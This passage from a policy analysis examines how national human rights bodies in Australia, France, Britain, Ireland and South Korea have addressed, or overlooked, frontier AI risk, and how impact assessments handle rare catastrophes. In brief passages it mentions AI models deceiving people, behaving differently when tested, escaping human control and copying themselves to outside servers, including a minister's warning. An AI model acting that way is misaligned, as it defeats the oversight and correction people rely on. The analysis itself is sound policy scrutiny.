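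The Commission addressed general-purpose models here, using the department's definitions of large language models and of multimodal foundation models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It treated these models mainly as a threat to privacy. It argued that developers train them on huge amounts of data, had been reluctant to disclose where the data came from, and had probably not asked permission to use much of it. It also warned that somebody could combine small, harmless-looking pieces of data into a detailed profile of a person, or identify people in supposedly anonymous records.

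The word "cyberattack" appears in the same discussion, but it refers to hackers stealing stored personal data, as they did from the health insurer Medibank in 2022.

The Commission gave about five pages to neurotechnology, which includes devices that read or alter brain activity, about four to the metaverse, a network of immersive virtual worlds, and roughly one to consumer chatbots. So it was willing to write about technologies that few Australians used and whose worst effects lay in the future. In July 2023 the metaverse was at least as speculative a subject as the misuse of language models, and ChatGPT already had about 100 million users.

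The Commission also had ample opportunity to comment. By its own list, it had already made six other submissions on technology that year, on subjects from education to modern slavery.

### Two inquiries in 2024

In May 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission gave evidence to a Senate committee on the adoption of AI. Its *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024) opens its discussion of harms by warning that powerful AI could "radically reshape economies and societies" within a decade, for better or worse. It then quotes a UN General Assembly resolution that lists the dangers of badly designed or malicious AI. The list ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

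That phrase is broad enough to include an engineered pandemic or an AI agent that escapes human control, but the Commission went directly to bias. One example was a program in American hospitals that required Black patients to be much sicker than white patients before it recommended the same care. Its designers had used past spending to estimate medical need, and less had been spent on Black patients. The Commission discussed deepfakes and foreign interference at greatest length. A faked picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, for example, caused the Dow Jones index to fall 0.3 per cent in four minutes.

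The Commission put disinformation first and cited the World Economic Forum, which had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years. That ranking supports giving the subject the most space, but it does not explain why the submission mentions accidents and malicious actors only in a quotation.

A more direct opportunity came on 5 September 2024, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Some systems would count as high-risk because of their intended use. The department also proposed a separate category for advanced general-purpose models, reasoning that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do. It asked whether the guardrails should apply to all of these models, and how to identify the riskiest ones, for example by the amount of computing power used to train them.

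The Australian Human Rights Commission did not answer those questions in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). The paper has 30 numbered paragraphs and eight recommendations, but the terms "general-purpose", "foundation model" and "language model" do not appear in its argument. It is dated 29 days after the proposals were published, which may partly explain the omission, although the Commission did address other detailed questions.

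The Commission supported a dedicated AI Act. It wanted the law to define high-risk AI by general principles and to list examples, starting with software for hiring, promotion and dismissal. It called for a ban on some uses, including sexual deepfakes and social scoring, and a moratorium on facial recognition in significant decisions until Parliament passed specific rules. It asked the government to write human rights into the guardrail on risk management and to make sure people could understand the information they received about an AI system.

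A list of uses works well for regulating hiring software, which has a known purpose, but poorly for a model that might both draft a job advertisement and explain a laboratory technique. The department had proposed its separate category for this reason, and the Commission neither supported nor opposed it.

The submission contains principles that would cover frontier risk. The Commission called for a "risk-based and preventative approach" and said that any classification should consider the full spectrum of rights. A preventative approach suits harms that cannot be undone, and the full spectrum of rights includes the right to life. But the Commission mainly discussed privacy, equality, employment and free expression.

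The Senate committee reported that November, after reading evidence from the Commission and many others, and went further than the Commission had. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reports that the committee recommended a new law with a list of high-risk uses, which must include general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. The committee also warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because people do not fully understand what it can do, according to Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*. The senators were generalists, like the Commission, and identified this risk from public evidence within a few months, so the Commission could probably have done the same.

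### What became of the commissioner

The government never created the AI Safety Commissioner. The Commission repeated the proposal in 2023 and twice in 2024, but the name changed. Its July 2023 submission has a chapter on an "artificial intelligence safety commissioner", whereas in both 2024 submissions the Commission asked for an "AI Commissioner". There is no sign that it meant anything by dropping "safety", though the timing is odd, since governments were then setting up safety institutes.

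In its guardrails paper, the government had suggested an independent regulator to monitor and enforce the new rules. The Commission welcomed this but thought it insufficient, because businesses and the public also needed education and existing regulators needed help. The Commission did not suggest that the new regulator test models, and it did not mention that Australia had by then committed to joining an international network of AI safety institutes.

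Ministers announced an Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Information Age reported that it would sit under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, monitor risks, help improve regulation across government and advise on changes to the law. Santow, who had moved to the University of Technology Sydney, welcomed the institute and expected it to "play a key role in protecting Australians from AI systems that cause harm" (UTS Human Technology Institute, 2025).

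The institute does some of what the commissioner would have done, such as following trends and advising regulators. It can also test models, which matters more for frontier risk. But it belongs to a government department, while the Commission had asked for an independent statutory office that would also educate the public. An adviser inside a department may find it harder to criticise the minister's policy in public.

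The guardrails made less progress. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government said it would build on existing law and cited the new institute as one of its protections. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Houses of Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026. Three months later the committee made more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a new safety regulator among them.

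### Brain implants, deepfakes and a minister's warning

The Commission's own large technology project of 2025 was about neurotechnology. In its report, published that October, the Commission called for a moratorium on using neurotechnology in criminal justice until the Australian Law Reform Commission had held an inquiry. It also wanted regular legal reviews of military applications, according to Medianet (2025). The Commission was therefore willing to address military technology and to call for a pause on a technology before it had done widespread damage.

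*Technology* (2026), a fact sheet dated 23 April, gives the fullest recent account of the Australian Human Rights Commission's position on AI. The Commission regretted the government's move away from mandatory guardrails and asked for well-funded oversight. It said that the AI Safety Institute could promote AI centred on human rights, depending on the institute's design, and might "to some extent" fulfil the Commission's proposal for an AI Commissioner. It noted that the institute would test emerging technologies but did not discuss what the institute should test them for. The Commission's stated priorities were to carry out the recommendations of the 2021 report and the neurotechnology report. It also raised data centres' use of energy and water.

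That July, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, told a forum in Sydney that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported the speech on 14 July and asked the government to be more ambitious. The next day the prime minister announced an AI framework, a set of national standards and an Office of AI in his own department.

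Lorraine Finlay, who succeeded Santow as Human Rights Commissioner in 2021, responded on 16 July in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future* (Finlay, 2026). She welcomed the framework but said that human rights were missing from it. She asked who benefits from AI, who bears the risk and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Her examples were a job interview, a public service, a person whom a system flags as a risk, and misinformation. She did not discuss Charlton's warning, although her question about who bears the risk would have led naturally to it. She was answering the prime minister in a short newspaper column, so this one omission proves little, though it fits the pattern of the previous five years.

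The Commission's latest major work on AI, the November 2026 report *Breaking Trust*, is about synthetic media. The Commission found that fake images, video and audio had become a cheap way to mislead voters and harass women, LGBTIQA+ people and ethnic minorities. "The risks are already here," Finlay said. The Commission recommended labels, better metadata and media literacy, according to Watson (2026), in *Human Rights Commission concerned over A.I deepfakes*.

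AI is a small part of the Australian Human Rights Commission's work. Its *Media releases* page lists 15 announcements from July to November 2026, and the only one on technology is about deepfakes. Others concern child protection, immigration detention, elder abuse and disability inclusion in golf. Another presents a report on human rights in emergency response, so the Commission does plan for events that endanger many people at once.

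### Grades and possible explanations

| Document | What prompted it | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Final report, March 2021 | The Commission's own project | Expressly set aside, as artificial general intelligence |
| Submission, July 2023 | An open question about AI risks | Absent from the ten sections on risk |
| Submission, May 2024 | A Senate inquiry into AI | Mentioned, on a generous reading |
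| Submission, October 2024 | Proposals that covered general-purpose models | Silent |
| Fact sheet, April 2026 | The Commission's review of human rights in Australia | Silent |
| Finlay's article, July 2026 | A new national AI framework | Silent |

The table omits the reports on neurotechnology and synthetic media because each has a narrower subject. The grade for 2021 is debatable, because the report sets aside a kind of technology and a strict reader could say that it never names the danger. The May 2024 grade rests entirely on a few words that the Commission quoted from the UN.

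The October 2024 submission is the strongest evidence of a gap, because the government had raised general-purpose models in its consultation paper and the Commission replied without discussing them. The Commission may have carried over a scope that made sense in 2021 without deciding to keep it. Nine of the submission's 25 notes cite the Commission's own 2021 report or its 2023 submission. Staff had four weeks to respond and would naturally start from positions the Commission had already approved, which came from a project limited to narrow AI.

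This explanation fits better than one based on a commissioner's personal views, because the approach outlasted a change of commissioner. A general dislike of speculation fits less well too, since the Commission wrote about the metaverse and brain implants. But the explanation is incomplete, because the Commission did add new subjects when it wanted to. Deepfakes, for example, went from a side issue to the centre of its work on AI. They have identifiable victims, many of them women, and connect easily to elections, free speech and discrimination.

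Leaving frontier risk to technical specialists has been reasonable since November 2025. That approach is less convincing for earlier years, when Australia had no plans for its own safety institute and the Commission was advising the government on what kind of AI body to create.

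## What other national institutions and equality bodies have published on AI

The Australian Commission kept to a scope it had set before ChatGPT's release. National bodies in France, Britain, Ireland and South Korea have had at least as much reason to look at the most capable models. The EU's AI Act, which applies in France and Ireland, places extra duties on the developers of very large models, and South Korea has a law with a similar provision. In Britain, Parliament's human rights committee held an inquiry into AI, and its chair cited warnings of existential threats. None of these national bodies appears to have treated frontier risk as a separate subject, though a few passages in their work come close to addressing it.

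### Opinions and guidelines from 2022

France's national human rights institution, an advisory committee known by its French initials, CNCDH, took up AI on its own initiative and unanimously adopted an opinion on 7 April 2022. The opinion contains nineteen recommendations, according to the CNCDH's press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022).

CNCDH's *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* (2022) first recommends that public institutions and the media use the term "Algorithmic Decision Support System" instead of "artificial intelligence". It argues that terms such as "artificial intelligence", "neural networks" and "deep learning" make software sound human, so people trust it too much or resist it for the wrong reasons. The opinion itself still uses "AI" for convenience.

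This complaint about hype was reasonable, but the replacement term implies that the software only supports a decision somebody else makes. That fits a program that flags benefit claims for an official to check, but not an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, let alone one that copies itself to another company's server. The Australian term "AI-informed decision making" has much the same limitation.

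The members also wanted the law to ban social scoring by companies as well as governments, interfaces that manipulate people to their detriment, and most emotion recognition. To judge whether a use is tolerable, they took a test from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires an interference with freedom to be appropriate to its aim, necessary and proportionate. A camera system that searches a railway station for a kidnapped child might pass, because it suits the aim, a slower search might not find the child, and the intrusion lasts an hour. The same system would probably fail the test if it ran all year to catch people without tickets.

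The test works only if someone can state the aim. A developer about to train a general-purpose model has no single aim to weigh against the possible harm, and the worst harm would come from a use the developer never intended.

The opinion mentions mass-casualty attacks as a reason to allow AI. The members wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places, except to prevent a serious and imminent threat to people's lives or to vital facilities. In that passage, they considered how AI could help the police stop an attack, but not how it could help the attackers.

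South Korea's commission had started earlier, in 2020, when it commented on a bill to promote the AI industry and asked the National Assembly to put human rights protections into such laws, according to The Asia Business Daily. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. In 2022 the commission wrote its own guidelines and recommended that the government follow them. They cover human dignity and autonomy, the duty to explain, self-determination, discrimination and human rights impact assessments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*.

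The Asia Pacific Forum's *NHRCK recommendation* describes the guidelines as covering both the development and use of AI. This is a useful difference from the Australian approach, because a dangerous ability can appear while a company is still developing a model. But the listed subjects are mostly about how a system treats the people it affects.

In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) announced in 2022 that it would monitor how public bodies used AI. It published guidance with practical examples to help organisations avoid breaking equality law. The EHRC's *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* attributes this work to emerging evidence that biased algorithms can disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race and sex.

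All these texts predate ChatGPT, so they matter here mainly because they set the terms for later work.

### Systems that depart from their designers' intentions

One paragraph of the French opinion comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything else these bodies are known to have published. In it, the CNCDH raises three objections to the European Commission's proposal to regulate AI through a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure.

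The members thought that technology would move faster than the list, since a single amendment could take six months to come into force. They also complained that the proposal put most duties on suppliers and few on the organisations that use AI. They wrote that a system based on deep learning can "evolve independently of the intentions of its designers", so a risk that nobody noticed at the design stage may appear during development or use.

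Their example was the chatbot Microsoft released on social media in 2016. Malicious users quickly got it to post abusive and racist comments, the opposite of what its programmers wanted.

This is broadly the first half of the worry about loss of control. The second half, which the members did not address, is that people might be unable to correct or stop the system. Microsoft was able to take its chatbot offline within a day. An AI agent that had copied itself to outside machines would be harder to stop.

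Their remedy is also poorly suited to frontier risk. They wanted every organisation that uses an AI system to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand and monitor it afterwards. An employer can do this for recruitment software by counting who gets an interview. But a bank that rents access to a large language model can do little to find out whether the model would help somebody make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Only the developer, or a safety institute with good access, has a real chance of finding out. The members did not propose removing any duties from suppliers, but they focused mostly on what users should do.

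The paragraph counts as "mentioned" only on a very generous reading. Still, it shows that a committee with few engineers could identify the underlying problem in 2022, using public sources and an example from a newspaper.

### General-purpose models in the French opinion of 2026

The CNCDH returned to the subject four years later, when general-purpose models were in everyday use. Its *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026), adopted on 25 June, is about the design of digital services. The members chose the topic themselves, so no minister or parliamentary committee had restricted them.

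They discussed general-purpose models directly, defining generative AI as a kind of general-purpose model that can produce text, sound, images or video. They observed that companies replace these models every few months, faster than users and regulators can keep up. They then focused on image generators and AI companions.

The main example on images was Grok, the AI built into the social network X. After its operators loosened its restrictions in December 2025, people used it to produce large numbers of sexual images of women without their consent, and some of children. On companions, the members cited a survey in which nearly 90 per cent of French people aged 11 to 25 used conversational AI, and about half of them told it intimate things. The members worried that such systems flatter their users, keep them talking and leave them more isolated.

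The members also considered what they called systemic risks, meaning harms that spread by chain reaction through a whole society. The three areas they named were public health, hatred and discrimination, and democracy.

The EU's AI Act uses the word "systemic" more broadly than the CNCDH does. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, lists the systemic risks of general-purpose models, which include lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber abilities and models that make copies of themselves. The CNCDH took its description of generative AI from recital 99 of the Act, but for systemic risk it followed the EU's law on online platforms, where the term mostly means what large social networks do to their users and to public debate. That was the natural choice for an opinion largely about social networks, but it meant that the opinion didn't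 discuss the systemic risks of general-purpose models, even though it discussed such models and systemic risk within a few pages of each other.

The members came closest to discussing catastrophic misuse in their passage on Grok. The research group AI Forensics had found people using it to make Nazi and Holocaust-denying material and messages of support for the Islamic State group. The members treated this as a problem of dangerous content. They did not raise the possibility that a person who wants propaganda for a terrorist group might also want help with an attack.

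The CNCDH does consider harms without identifiable victims. It recommended new law partly on the basis of a 2025 modelling study that attributed 600,000 additional cases of depression and 800 suicides among French people born between 1990 and 2021 to excessive use of social media. These were estimates for a whole generation, and nobody can identify the 800 people. However, the harm had already begun, and the CNCDH's members knew the technology well.

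Several of its remedies would suit frontier models. The members said regulators had focused for too long on content moderation and should control how companies design their services. They proposed a blacklist of forbidden design practices, updated every six months, and a grey list of practices presumed harmful unless the company proves otherwise. They also wanted companies to be liable for damage caused by design and whistleblowers to be better protected, since employees are sometimes the only people who know what a company has built.

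If an engineer at an AI laboratory saw a model copy itself to an outside server during a test, and managers decided to release it anyway, the engineer would need that kind of protection. Presuming the model unsafe until the company shows otherwise would also put the burden of proof on the people with access to the test results. The CNCDH designed these rules with infinite scrolling and video autoplay in mind, but the reasoning does not depend on those features.

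In April 2026, CNCDH (2026) had already supported controls on what a model may produce. It wanted anyone offering AI-made sexual images of a real person to obtain that person's explicit consent before generating them. It also wanted a ban on generating sexual images of children, even when no real child appears, with an exception for plainly artistic or educational work. Rules against a model giving instructions for a biological weapon would similarly stop the output before anyone could share it.

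Disinformation, part of the CNCDH's third systemic risk, has drawn much more attention from European institutions generally. ENNHRI gave it a separate chapter in its 2026 report on the rule of law, and members described campaigns directed at their own institutions. That experience may partly explain why they write about disinformation so readily.

### South Korea's rules for very large systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry, regulates uses of AI that have a large impact on people, and imposes safety duties on systems whose training takes at least 10²⁶ calculations in total. A machine doing a billion billion calculations per second would take just over three years to do that many.

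Korean civil society groups thought this threshold far too high. In the *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, they pointed out that no system in Korea had reached it and asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover systems trained with a tenth as much computing. They also objected to exempting AI used for defence and national security, where they saw the most serious danger to the right to life. They did not connect that right with the threshold for general-purpose models.

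The commission appears to have had little influence on the law. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, a campaigner from the coalition AI Civil Action said that the science ministry led the drafting and did not consult the commission, even though the Act provides for assessments of AI's impact on basic rights. This is one side's account, since AI Civil Action was lobbying for changes to the law and complained that it had been left out too. If the account is right, we can learn very little from the text of the Act about what the commission thinks of large models.

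In September 2025, South Korea's human rights commission sent the Speaker of the National Assembly a resolution urging "careful consideration" of an amendment that would suspend some of the obligations on companies in the country's AI law, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). Those obligations may have included the duties for very large systems. If so, the commission helped to defend a frontier safety rule, which none of the European bodies is known to have done. But its support for the obligations as a whole is weak evidence that it was concerned about that rule in particular.

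The commission's research plans suggest that its own interest lies in AI's effect on workers. On 4 March 2026, six weeks after the Act took effect, it announced four surveys of human rights conditions in the country. One is about AI and labour rights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission to Conduct Four Human Rights Situation Surveys in 2026* (2026). This is a large topic, and a sensible one for a body with investigators and a record of employment cases.

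### Evidence to parliaments in Britain and Ireland

The EHRC has broadened its work on AI since 2022, but mostly within equality and privacy. In June 2023 it told the government that it agreed with regulating AI through existing regulators, with some central coordination, but thought the plans did not go far enough. Its *Our response to the UK Government's White Paper on AI regulation* (2023) refers to discrimination and threats to human rights in areas from recruitment to law enforcement.

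It later published an update on its approach to AI that compared current AI systems with Horizon, the faulty accounting software that led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of British sub-postmasters. The commission said current systems are "many times more powerful and complex" than Horizon, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. The comparison is a good one for software that officials trust too much. But the commission presents greater power as a reason to expect the same kind of scandal on a larger scale, and doesn't address whether a more powerful system could do something that Horizon never could.

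The EHRC then had a chance to say more, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, took written evidence on AI until September 2025 and afterwards held public hearings. In Alton (2025), *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, Lord Alton, the committee's chair at the time, recounted that he had quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on "existential threats posed by AI" and had said that their warnings were the context for the inquiry.

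The committee also invited at least one witness from the field of AI safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design, among the three witnesses on 14 January 2026. According to the committee, that session was about how to embed safety measures in AI. The committee had therefore already shown interest in the most serious risks when the EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, gave evidence three weeks later.

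In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Lord Alton first asked Stephenson and officials from the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office which AI matters fell within their remits and whether any harmful ones fell outside. Stephenson said that the EHRC had a very wide remit. She named privacy, fair trial, non-discrimination, and freedom of association and assembly as the human rights that AI would engage, but did not name the right to life.

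She mentioned general-purpose models once in her evidence, when she said that AI is "not one thing" and ranges from specific tools such as live facial recognition to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Grok. Her example of an area with too little regulation was social security. The tax authority had used data to identify people who had supposedly left the country while still claiming child benefit, but 63 per cent of them had not left for good.

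When asked whether the regulators left anything uncovered, the Ofcom official, Andrew Breeze, said nothing immediately came to mind. He later said Ofcom found the AI Security Institute's work helpful because Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", meaning the models beneath the products. That is a substantial gap. Stephenson also confirmed that the EHRC could not approve or refuse a new AI product before its release, and the Information Commissioner's Office had no veto either. Nobody in the room connected these facts with the danger of an unsafe model.

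The committee's members share responsibility for that, because they asked Stephenson about bias, children, funding and the EHRC's own use of AI to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses, but never about dangerous abilities or loss of control. The session also had to cover three regulators.

Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when Parliament set it at the minimum then needed for the EHRC's statutory work. She called this a 35 per cent cut over ten years and expected only a small increase for the coming year. Ofcom, by comparison, employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. With more money for AI, she said, the EHRC would work with other regulators, examine social security and criminal justice, and look at how AI could help disabled people. She did not include frontier risk in these plans, so a larger budget alone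 would probably not have put it on the EHRC's agenda.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, by then chaired by Alex Sobel, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and credited the government with reducing some risks, "especially around national security". It said that developers could too easily pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems, and wanted responsibility to lie with whoever could best prevent the harm. That principle fits frontier risk much better than the emphasis on users in the French opinion of 2022.

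In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel called for a single AI regulator and warned that the country was unprepared for AI's consequences, "however potentially dire they may be". Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, later joined other groups in writing to the prime minister about the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The inquiry is the clearest example in any of the four countries of existential risk entering an official human rights discussion, but politicians raised the subject, and the national institution that gave evidence did not take it up.

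Ireland's commission has had similar opportunities. In October 2025 its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, told a parliamentary committee that AI use in public services carries "high risks", described cases of algorithmic discrimination abroad, and warned against a "self-interested, anti-regulation discourse" (The Irish Times, *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears*, 2025). The following year the commission told another committee that the oversight system in the government's AI bill would not be independent enough (Irish Legal News, *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law*). The commission raised independence as a general requirement for protecting rights, but it would also matter for frontier risk, since a supervisor under political pressure may be slow to act against a large investor.

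### Why equality law narrows the subject

An equality body has a narrower remit than these institutions, because equality law depends on comparing how different groups fare. Suppose an employer uses software to choose whom to interview, and it selects 50 of the 200 women who apply and 100 of 200 equally qualified men. The employer applied the same procedure to everyone, but women had half the chance of an interview. This is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify the procedure.

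A general catastrophe would endanger everyone, so nobody could make such a comparison or point to a protected characteristic as the reason they were at risk. The same is true of the bookkeeper's complaint about an escaped model.

The harm might be unequal, though. Most pandemics kill some groups at much higher rates than others, and age and disability are protected characteristics in British law. An attack that disabled hospital computers would most harm people who depend on regular treatment. An equality body could therefore ask whether the government had considered older and disabled people in its plans for an AI-related emergency.

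British public authorities must have due regard to equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition. The police had failed to recognise that the technology might work less well for some groups. According to the Discrimination Law Association, the judgment means that an authority cannot rely on a lack of evidence to show that it has met the duty, and must look into the risk, especially when the technology is new.

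That is a cautious approach to uncertainty, and human rights bodies could usefully apply it to frontier models. But the duty concerns how a harm is distributed, so a government could fully comply by planning for disabled people in an emergency without making the emergency less likely.

France has separate bodies for human rights and equality, and their choice of topics shows how much the mandate matters. The CNCDH has written about social scoring, courts, addictive design and democracy. The Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits), which is both equality body and ombudsman, has concentrated on unequal treatment. In 2017 it warned that algorithms for detecting welfare fraud singled out certain categories of people, and in 2020 it called for collective action with the French data protection authority. Its *Algorithmes et discriminations* places that call within the institution's work against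 discrimination.

ActuIA's *Protéger les droits fondamentaux à l'ère de l'IA* reports that when the EU was drafting its AI Act, the Defender asked for new supervisory authorities to consult equality bodies and for funding so that they could cooperate. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, had taken the same position in *Regulating for an Equal AI* (2020), a report by the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters on using equality law against biased systems.

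Much work remains in that narrower field. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which is also an equality body, found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex. According to the APC, an international network of digital rights groups, South Korea has no comprehensive anti-discrimination law, and it is unclear whether existing rules can deal effectively with discrimination by AI. A body that has not yet secured basic protection against biased software has a fair reason to work on that first.

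This explanation is convincing for a body that deals only with equality, but less so for the EHRC, which also has a human rights mandate and a remit that Stephenson called very wide.

### The documents compared

The table covers 14 documents and statements from five national bodies. Those known only through press releases, summaries or news reports have no grade.

| Body | Year | Type of document | Main subjects | General-purpose models | Frontier risk |
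|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's commission | 2020 | Opinion on a bill | Rights safeguards in laws promoting AI | Not a main subject | No grade |
| South Korea's commission | 2022 | Guidelines | Dignity, explanation, discrimination, impact assessment | Not a main subject | No grade |
| South Korea's commission | 2025 | Resolution to parliament | Keeping companies' legal obligations | Covered by the law at issue | No grade |
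| South Korea's commission | 2026 | Survey plan | AI and labour rights | Not a main subject | No grade |
| CNCDH, France | 2022 | Opinion | Banned uses, duties of users, individual decisions | Predates their wide use | Mentioned, on a very generous reading |
| CNCDH, France | April 2026 | Position on a proposed ban | Sexual deepfakes | Limits on what they may generate | No grade |
| CNCDH, France | June 2026 | Opinion | Addictive design, deepfakes, AI companions | Defined and discussed | Absent from its three systemic risks |
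| EHRC, Britain | 2022 | Guidance for public bodies | Discrimination | Not a main subject | No grade |
| EHRC, Britain | 2023 | Response to a white paper | Discrimination, role of regulators | Not a main subject | No grade |
| EHRC, Britain | 2024 | Regulatory update | Bias, lack of resources | Not a main subject | No grade |
| EHRC, Britain | 2026 | Oral evidence | Bias, privacy, funding, gaps in regulation | Named once | Silent |
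| Ireland's commission | 2025 | Oral evidence | Public services, discrimination | Not a main subject | No grade |
| Ireland's commission | 2026 | Oral evidence | Independence of AI oversight | Not a main subject | No grade |
| Defender of Rights, France | 2020 | Joint appeal | Discrimination by algorithms | Not a main subject | No grade |

The two French opinions and the EHRC's evidence are the strongest items. The CNCDH chose its own topics, and in 2026 it discussed general-purpose models and society-wide risk. Stephenson was asked an open question about harms outside her remit. These were three prominent chances to raise frontier risk, and they produced at most one sentence about systems that depart from their designers' intentions. The other documents show what each body considered most important, but a journalist or press officer could have left a relevant paragraph out of any of them.

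The fourteen documents come from five bodies, so they also amount to fewer than fourteen independent observations. Staff reuse positions that their institution has already approved, as the Australian submissions showed. Four papers from the EHRC are therefore weaker evidence than one paper each from four commissions.

The coverage is also geographically narrow, since all five bodies are in rich European or East Asian countries with well-documented debates about AI. These documents give no basis for grading the institutions of Canada, New Zealand, India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Kenya or South Africa, or the research institutes of Denmark, Germany and Norway. Those bodies may still have written about AI. GANHRI's *Digital Rights in Action* (2026) reports that NHRIs from every region discussed AI in Geneva in 2026, along with digital inclusion, online harm to women and the environmental cost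 of technology.

Exceptions are harder to find when they aren't published in English. Much of the South Korean commission's work, for example, is available only in Korean, and English-language coverage favours the parts that interest foreign companies and other human rights bodies. Any missed exceptions may be most likely to come from the research institutes, because they employ specialists and don't handle individual complaints.

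These documents may not reflect any recent changes. The latest one with a firm date is the French opinion of June 2026, published three months before the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights issued his warning about AI. Most NHRIs take months to prepare and adopt a formal opinion, so a considered response to the warning might not appear before 2027.

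## How human rights impact assessments handle rare catastrophes

A human rights impact assessment is a structured procedure that a company or public agency follows to find, rate and reduce a project's effects on people's rights. Different people design the form and fill it in, so an assessment, unlike an opinion or a submission, can cover risks that its designers never considered. A commission could design a form without thinking about engineered pandemics, and a developer who answered the questions honestly might still have to record that danger. Whether the form draws out such a risk depends on where it begins and how it scores the answers.

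Several human rights bodies have made tools for assessing human rights impacts. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Phase 3* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) explains how to rate the effects of digital products and services. The most detailed questionnaire is the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), by the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission. The Law Commission proposes legal reforms and the Ontario Human Rights Commission is a provincial body, but Canada's national commission worked with them on the assessment, which is the first of its kind based specifically on Canadian human rights law, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO and OHRC Release Human Rights AI Impact Assessment*. Its use is voluntary, and the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) noted that Canadian law did not yet specifically require AI impact assessments.

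The Australian Commission developed a tool with National Australia Bank for assessing AI-informed decisions in banking, according to IAPP's *Tool addresses AI impact in Australian banking*. The tool covers only that industry. Because it keeps the Commission's 2021 term "AI-informed decisions", an assessor can use it only when there is a decision to assess.

### The steps of an assessment

The employer whose software rejected the bookkeeper in Brisbane would start by describing the software and its purpose. Using Ontario's questionnaire, the employer would state the system's function, rank its objectives, name who benefits and who could be harmed, and explain why the employer prefers AI to the alternatives. Assessors using the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is voluntary guidance for governments and companies, begin similarly by outlining the system's purpose,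 the settings in which people will use it and the data it will process.

These early questions can end a project. ENNHRI cites an assessment in Rotterdam that concluded the city should not use a fraud detection system, because of doubts that the system could be transparent and lawful enough.

Next, the employer identifies the people affected, mainly job applicants, and groups them by age, sex, disability and other characteristics. Kernell and Veiberg want assessors to talk to these people, or to proxies who can speak for them if the product is not yet in use. The employer then lists the rights at stake, such as equality, privacy and work, and rates how serious each effect is. The tools differ most in how they rate seriousness.

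The employer then chooses measures to reduce the harm. UNDP's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* describes an assessment of AI for medical imaging. The most urgent problem was that the training data came mostly from European healthcare facilities. The remedies were to add data from non-European patients, tell doctors about the tool's limits and disclose how the developer had obtained the data. The last step is monitoring. The Ontario bodies recommend repeating their assessment every year, and within 90 days of any material change.

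The same steps work less well for a law firm that rents a large language model to summarise contracts. The firm gives "summarising contracts" as the purpose, lists its clients and staff as the people affected, and notes a risk to confidentiality. It decides that a lawyer should check every summary. Even if the firm does all this honestly and carefully, it never considers that the same model could help somebody grow a virus, because nobody at the firm plans to use it that way.

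### Ontario's six categories

Users of Ontario's tool answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to the main questions, and the pattern of answers places the system in one of six categories. The tool has no numerical scores.

Question 5 is the most important. It covers whether the system makes a decision or provides information or a score that may influence one, which hiring software clearly does. Question 6 lists employment as a sensitive area, and question 10 gives age discrimination in job applications as an example of a known problem. The employer therefore has to test whether the results differ by age and whether the program relies on proxies for age, such as career length. If the employer finds a difference it cannot justify, the software falls into Category VI, the most serious. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission advise organisations in this category to consider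 limiting or abandoning the system.

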